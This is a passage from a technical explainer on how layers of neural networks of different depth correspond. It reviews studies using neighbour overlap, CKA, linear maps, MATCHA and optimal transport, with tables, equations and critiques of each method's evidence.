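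In one example, Wolfram and Schein compared the ten nearest neighbours of a text about a series of articles on ice climbing at different layers of two models. Layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B had seven neighbours in common. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma had six in common, but layers 10 and 30 of Llama had none.

The two pairs of layers are supposed to be at corresponding depths. The arithmetic shows how loose that is:

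| Llama layer (of 32) | Relative depth | Gemma layer (of 42) | Relative depth | Gemma layer at the same relative depth as Llama's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 20 | 0.48 | 13 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 40 | 0.95 | 39 |

The later pair is almost exactly proportional in depth. In the earlier pair, the Gemma layer is seven layers deeper than its proportional position. The example uses a single text and only illustrates the method, so layer 20 may not be the best match for layer 10. Still, the two layers agree on most of the list, and a strict rule of relative depth wouldn't have paired them.

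In the similarity matrices, overlap is highest along the diagonal, between layers at similar relative depths. Middle layers match about as well as early and late ones. The models compared include Falcon Mamba, which has no attention layers, so the pattern isn't unique to transformers.

### What the significance tests establish

To test the pattern, Wolfram and Schein had to define a diagonal for a matrix that isn't square. If the deeper model has $n$ layers and the shallower one has $m$, their region contains deeper layer $i$ and shallower layer $j$ whenever

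$$j \le i \le j + n - m.$$

This covers Gemma layers 10 to 20 for Llama layer 10, and Gemma layers 30 to 40 for Llama layer 30. Both example pairs are therefore at the edge of the region.

The average overlap was higher inside the region than outside it for every pair of models. In t-tests that treat all the entries as independent, the largest p-value across the pairs was 8 × 10⁻⁷. But neighbouring entries aren't independent, because neighbouring layers are similar. Wolfram and Schein therefore cut each matrix into 5×5 blocks and reassembled blocks at random 100,000 times, which keeps the local similarity but scrambles the large-scale pattern. The largest p-value was then 0.0048, and with 10×10 blocks it was 0.015.

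So every pair of models has some diagonal structure, but the region can be very wide. It contains about a quarter of the matrix for Llama-8B and Gemma. For models with 80 and 32 layers, it contains 61% of the matrix, or 49 of the deeper model's layers for each layer of the shallower one. A higher average over a region that size could occur whether each layer has one match, a dozen, or no clear best match. The test also doesn't show that the layers line up in strict proportion.

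Some of the pairs also aren't independent, because the 24 models include instruction-tuned versions of others in the set, which started from the same weights. Shared weights can't explain the diagonal between models from different companies, so pairs from different companies should count for more.

Whether a layer has a match at its own depth also depends partly on the input texts. When Wolfram and Schein replaced the web texts with random strings of letters, numbers and punctuation, different models still shared many neighbours, but the diagonal disappeared. Early and late layers both tended to group strings by their last few characters, so an early layer of one model could match a late layer of another. The middle layers matched poorly between models.

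### Depth does not stretch evenly

The early layers of Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B match almost one for one by layer number. Many of Llama's middle layers correspond to only a few of Mistral's, and the late layers are all fairly similar to one another.

Wolfram and Schein suggest that language models of any size have to parse their input, so the first 15 to 20 layers generally correspond with little compression. The middle layers may do more abstract and optional work, which a small model can do in fewer steps.

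Taken literally, that is a large departure from relative depth. Layer 15 is 47% of the way through the Mistral model but only 19% of the way through the Llama one. Relative depth would pair Mistral's layer 15 with Llama's layer 37 or 38. If the two layer 15s match instead, the remaining 17 Mistral layers would correspond to 65 Llama layers, nearly four each. But the same study reports that best matches never stray far from proportional in any pair of models. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the one-for-one stretch is much shorter than 15 layers in this pair.

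A layer that matches one late layer matches its neighbours nearly as well, probably because late blocks change the activations only slightly. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured how much each block of Llama-3.1-70B adds to the residual stream, relative to what is already there. The contribution falls sharply around the middle and stays low until the last few layers. Skipping a block in the second half also has very little effect on what the model computes for later tokens.

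Csordás and colleagues also compared two models of different depth directly, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They fitted a separate linear map from every layer $m$ of the small model to every layer $l$ of the large one, and measured the relative error

$$\frac{\lVert h_l^{14B} - f_{lm}(h_m^{1.5B})\rVert_2}{\lVert h_l^{14B}\rVert_2}.$$

Csordás and colleagues used direct matching to predict a large model's activations from a small model's, without then running the large model on the predictions. The errors had a clear diagonal pattern, with layers at the same relative depth predicting each other best. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the large model is more like a stretched version of the small one. If the large model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, the small model's activations should predict those layers poorly, and the number of predictable layers would be close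 to the number of layers in the small model.

The diagonal is good evidence that the two models go through similar stages in the same order, but weaker evidence that the large model computes nothing new. The error is measured relative to the size of the whole activation vector, so a map can have a low error if it predicts the largest components and misses small ones, and new computation could easily be in the small ones. The result also comes from a single pair of models in one family, where similar training data could make the match unusually close.

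In a more controlled experiment, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*) trained small transformers on pairs of artificial languages. Sentences in these languages have a hidden tree structure, and the two languages in a pair share the upper levels of the tree. The best way to predict the next token is known exactly. For a four-level tree it takes seven steps, which work up from the tokens to the larger phrases and back down to the next token. The representations of a sentence and its translation were most alike in the middle layers, where a network following these steps would be handling the shared levels. In transformers with more layers than the task needs, the same pattern of similarity stretched over the extra layers.

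That is stretching in a case where the necessary computation is known, although Doshi and colleagues compared translations layer by layer and didn't match the layers of shallow networks to those of deep ones. They also found that training can lead to a different solution, depending on the amount of data and how often it mixes the two languages. That solution works up the tree in the same way but comes all the way back down in one final layer. If two networks learned different solutions, their layers would probably match on the way up the tree but not on the way down, even if both networks had the same number of layers.

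### Learning which layers correspond

The studies so far score one pair of layers at a time. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead predict each layer of a target model from all the layers of a source model at once, using a method called MATCHA that they describe in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. They used about a thousand prompts and trained MATCHA separately on each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models have 16 to 36 layers each.

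Let $X^s$ hold the source model's activations for the last token of a prompt, with one row per layer. MATCHA learns a query vector for each target layer, which makes up the rows of $Q$, and computes a key for each source layer from its activations. The layer map is

$$\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(X^s W^K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $W^K$ is a trainable matrix and $d$ is the length of a key. Each row of $\alpha$ belongs to one target layer and contains positive weights that add up to 1. A row might put weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on source layers 7, 8 and 9. Multiplying $\alpha$ by $X^s$ blends the source layers accordingly. A linear projection and a small nonlinear network, both shared by all layers, then convert each blend into the target model's coordinates. Because the keys depend on the activations, the weights can change from prompt to prompt.

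Sudakov and colleagues compared this with fixed pairings. Pairing by relative depth gives target layer $l_t$ the source layer

$$l_s = \left\lfloor \frac{L_s}{L_t}\, l_t \right\rfloor,$$

where $L_s$ and $L_t$ are the two models' layer counts and the brackets mean rounding down. From the 36 layers of Qwen2.5-3B to the 16 of Llama-3.2-1B, target layer 8 gets source layer 18. Another fixed pairing counts back from the output, which gives target layer 8 source layer 28. In both cases they trained the same kind of projection and nonlinear network, so only the choice of layers differed.

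The table gives recall, the share of test prompts for which the true target activations were closest to the prediction. With 300 test prompts, guessing would score about 0.003.

| Direction | Ordered pairs | Relative depth | Counting back from the output | MATCHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal depth | 6 | 0.727 | 0.716 | 0.833 |
| Deeper to shallower | 18 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.847 |
| Shallower to deeper | 18 | 0.686 | not possible | 0.808 |

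MATCHA clearly predicts best. Its layer maps mostly follow the order of depth, and each target layer matches a band of neighbouring source layers. Much of the weight is near equal relative depth, but when the models differ in depth, the band often departs from this in the middle. The maps are less clear for pairs that include Gemma.

When the models have equal depth, the fixed pairings use exactly the same layers, so the gap of 0.011 between them must come from training. From deeper to shallower models, they use different layers, sometimes ten or more apart, but their recall is practically identical. Relative depth does better, 0.918 to 0.874, in the reverse check, which starts from the true activations and looks for the closest prediction. Relative depth may well be the better rule, but much of the success seems to come from a flexible projection that can work with many different layers.

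### Reusing a hallucination probe

Predicting activations is more useful if tools built for one model work on another. Sudakov and colleagues trained linear probes to detect when a target model answered trivia questions incorrectly, and kept the probe from the best-performing layer. They then converted a source model's activations into the target's and applied the probe without retraining it. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance.

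Pairing layers by relative depth works nearly as well as MATCHA's learned map, which helps in two of the three settings. Between models of equal depth, the probe scored 0.683 with MATCHA and 0.646 with relative depth. From shallower to deeper models, the scores were 0.693 and 0.664. From deeper to shallower models, they were 0.658 and 0.654, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. All six scores are modest for a detector.

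### Does better prediction from several layers rule out a single match?

Sudakov and colleagues describe the correspondence between layers as inherently multi-layer. Their main evidence comes from keeping only the $k$ source layers with the largest weights for each target layer. Retrieval was much worse with $k=1$ than with several layers, and it was best with the full map.

They rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1 again, but they don't describe retraining anything else. The projection and the nonlinear network had learned from blends of several layers, and with $k=1$ they received only one. Some of the loss probably comes from this mismatch. The relative-depth version is a fairer guide to what one layer can do, since its projection was trained on single layers. It still reached a recall of roughly 0.7. But it picks layers by formula, so a well-chosen single layer might do better.

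Unlike relative depth, MATCHA combines several layers, and its weights change with the prompt. Performance dropped significantly when Sudakov and colleagues trained versions with the same weights for every prompt, so part of MATCHA's advantage comes from adapting to the prompt. Using several layers isn't enough by itself to beat relative depth, since a fixed map that weighted source layers by their CKA with the target layer had a recall of 0.544 to 0.634, well below that of relative depth.

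More fundamentally, a layer can have one clear best match and still be easier to predict from several layers. In an invented example, the target is a number $t$. Source layer 8 holds $t$ plus an error with variance 1, source layer 9 holds $t$ plus an error with variance 4, and the errors are independent. Layer 8 is obviously the better match. But the best weighted average puts 0.8 on layer 8 and 0.2 on layer 9, and its error is

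$$0.8^2 \times 1 + 0.2^2 \times 4 = 0.8.$$

Adding a second layer with four times the error of the first reduces the error by a fifth, because the two errors partly cancel. In a real network, errors in neighbouring layers are correlated, which makes the benefit smaller but doesn't usually remove it.

The results are good evidence that no single layer supplies everything useful for predicting its counterpart. They don't show whether each layer has one best match by a clear margin. Training a separate version on each source layer alone and comparing the scores would show how far the best layer is ahead of the next.

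### Spreading each match under a global constraint

Finding each layer's best match separately can pair many layers with the same one and leave others unmatched. Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, prevent this by matching all the layers together.

Optimal transport is a way to move a quantity from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Shah and Khosla apply it twice. For each pair of layers, they first match neurons whose responses correlate, allowing one neuron to match a blend of others, and the leftover mismatch becomes the cost $C_{\ell m}$ of pairing layer $\ell$ with layer $m$. They then choose how much of each layer to assign to each other layer. With $L$ layers in the first network and $M$ in the second, the plan $P$ solves

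$$\min_{P \ge 0}\; \sum_{\ell,m} C_{\ell m} P_{\ell m} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_m P_{\ell m} = \frac{1}{L}, \qquad \sum_\ell P_{\ell m} = \frac{1}{M}.$$

Every layer must give away its full share, and every layer on the other side must receive exactly its share.

The constraint largely determines whether matches are single or spread. If the networks have equal depth, there is always an optimal plan that pairs the layers one to one, whatever the activations are like. If the depths differ, some spreading is unavoidable. With two layers on one side and three on the other, each of the two has ½ to give and each of the three takes ⅓. If the order is preserved, the plan has to be

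$$P = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac13 & \tfrac16 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac16 & \tfrac13 \end{pmatrix},$$

which splits the middle layer between both. Finding that a layer in a shallow model spreads over several in a deeper one is therefore no evidence that it really matches several.

The order of the matches is more informative because the constraint does not favour it. In six comparisons between Llama and Qwen models, the plans ran along the diagonal, matching early layers with early layers and late layers with late ones. Choosing each layer's best match separately produced a much noisier pattern.

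Shah and Khosla used the plan to reconstruct the activations of the first model's neurons from those of the second model's, and correlated the result with the real activations on new prompts. To see how much the layer assignments matter, they also shuffled the plan so that each layer received another layer's assignment. The table orders the model pairs by the ratio of the second model's layer count to the first's.

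| First model (layers) | Second model (layers) | Optimal transport | Shuffled layers | Single best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B (16) | Qwen-2.5 3B (36) | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| Llama-3.2 1B (16) | Llama-3.2 3B (28) | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.505 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B (24) | Qwen-2.5 3B (36) | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.477 |
| Llama-3.2 3B (28) | Qwen-2.5 3B (36) | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.346 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B (24) | Llama-3.2 3B (28) | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.524 |
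| Qwen-2.5 0.5B (24) | Llama-3.2 1B (16) | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.511 |

The full plan always scores highest, but shuffled layers get 91% to 98% of its score. Choosing the right layers adds surprisingly little.

In the top four rows, a blend of the wrong layers beats the single best layer. The plan has to spread each layer the most in these pairs, so the likely reason is averaging, as in the example with two noisy layers. This also makes MATCHA's results harder to interpret, since some of the benefit of combining layers may not depend on which layers correspond.

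Shah and Khosla also matched seven regions of the visual cortex between people who had looked at the same photographs. The plans matched each region to the same region in the other person, and shuffling them cut the score to between 55% and 60%. Matching the right regions matters far more here than matching the right layers does in the language models.

The language models' layers could match more sharply than these results show, because the method pairs individual neurons even though the axes of a transformer's residual stream are arbitrary. Allowing a rotation raised the score between two vision transformers, DINOv2 Small and Large, from 0.353 to 0.778, and generally gave clearer diagonals. Allowing rotations for the language models would have taken too much compute.

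### Image networks and stitched ensembles

Residual image networks show the same kind of ordered, shared matching. In one example, *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (Lin, Herbst and Jegelka, 2026) compares 27 points in a ResNet-56 with 9 points in a ResNet-20, both trained on CIFAR-10. Consecutive layers of the ResNet-56 tend to have the same best match in the ResNet-20, or neighbouring ones, and deeper layers match deeper layers.

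The scores in this example are predictions from a separate network, which Lin and colleagues trained to estimate the CKA between two layers from the weights that lead up to them, without running any images through the networks. Its predictions correlate with measured similarity across many pairs of layers, but a single predicted matrix serves more as an illustration than as a measurement. This example also can't distinguish the effect of relative depth from that of the architecture. Both networks have three stages with different grid sizes, and each stage takes up a third of the blocks, so matching by stage looks much the same as matching by relative depth.

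Some methods match layers in order by design. In *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data*, Guijt, Thierens and colleagues (2025) trained separate networks to outline organs on scans from two hospitals, then combined them as if the hospitals could share models but not data. They joined pairs of layers with stitches in both directions and averaged the stitched and original activations. They chose the pairs with a sequence-matching algorithm that accounts for each layer's position, and allowed matches only between layers working at the same image scale.

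Layer order matters because the two networks could otherwise each need the other's output before continuing. This would happen if layer 5 of network A fed layer 2 of network B while layer 3 of B fed layer 4 of A. The pairs are mostly one to one, which Guijt and colleagues attribute to the networks' nearly identical architectures. This makes them sensible places to put stitches, but not independent evidence that each layer matches only one layer in the other network.

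### How the diagonal and the triangle can both be right

These diagonals are compatible with the triangle from task loss matching, where a late layer can replace almost any earlier one, because the methods score different things. Neighbour overlap and CKA compare geometry, while the linear maps, MATCHA and optimal transport measure how well one set of activations predicts another. None of these scores depends on whether the receiver's remaining layers produce the right answer, which is what task loss matching measures.

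An image has different nearest neighbours in a late layer that groups cats together than in an early layer that groups images by colour, so the two layers have low neighbour overlap. A stitch trained on task loss can still succeed, because the stitched network only has to output the right label. The same pair of layers can therefore score low on neighbour overlap, which gives a diagonal matrix, and high on stitching, which gives a triangular one.

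Neighbour overlap, like CKA, is symmetric, so it couldn't produce a triangle. Balogh and Jelasity's ResNet-18s are the clearest evidence that both patterns can coexist, since they had a diagonal under CKA and a triangle under task loss matching.

The two kinds of score are still related. Lin and colleagues used their predicted similarities to choose 5 of 20 possible connections between networks before training any stitches. These connections lost less accuracy than those chosen by the other methods they tried, even though the predictor had not been trained on stitching results. High similarity is a useful sign that a stitch will work, but low similarity is a much less reliable sign that it will fail, particularly when the sender's layer is the later one.

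For language models, the evidence here covers only geometry and prediction. To test whether they also have a triangle, researchers would have to stitch every layer of one model to every layer of another, training and scoring each stitch on next-token loss.
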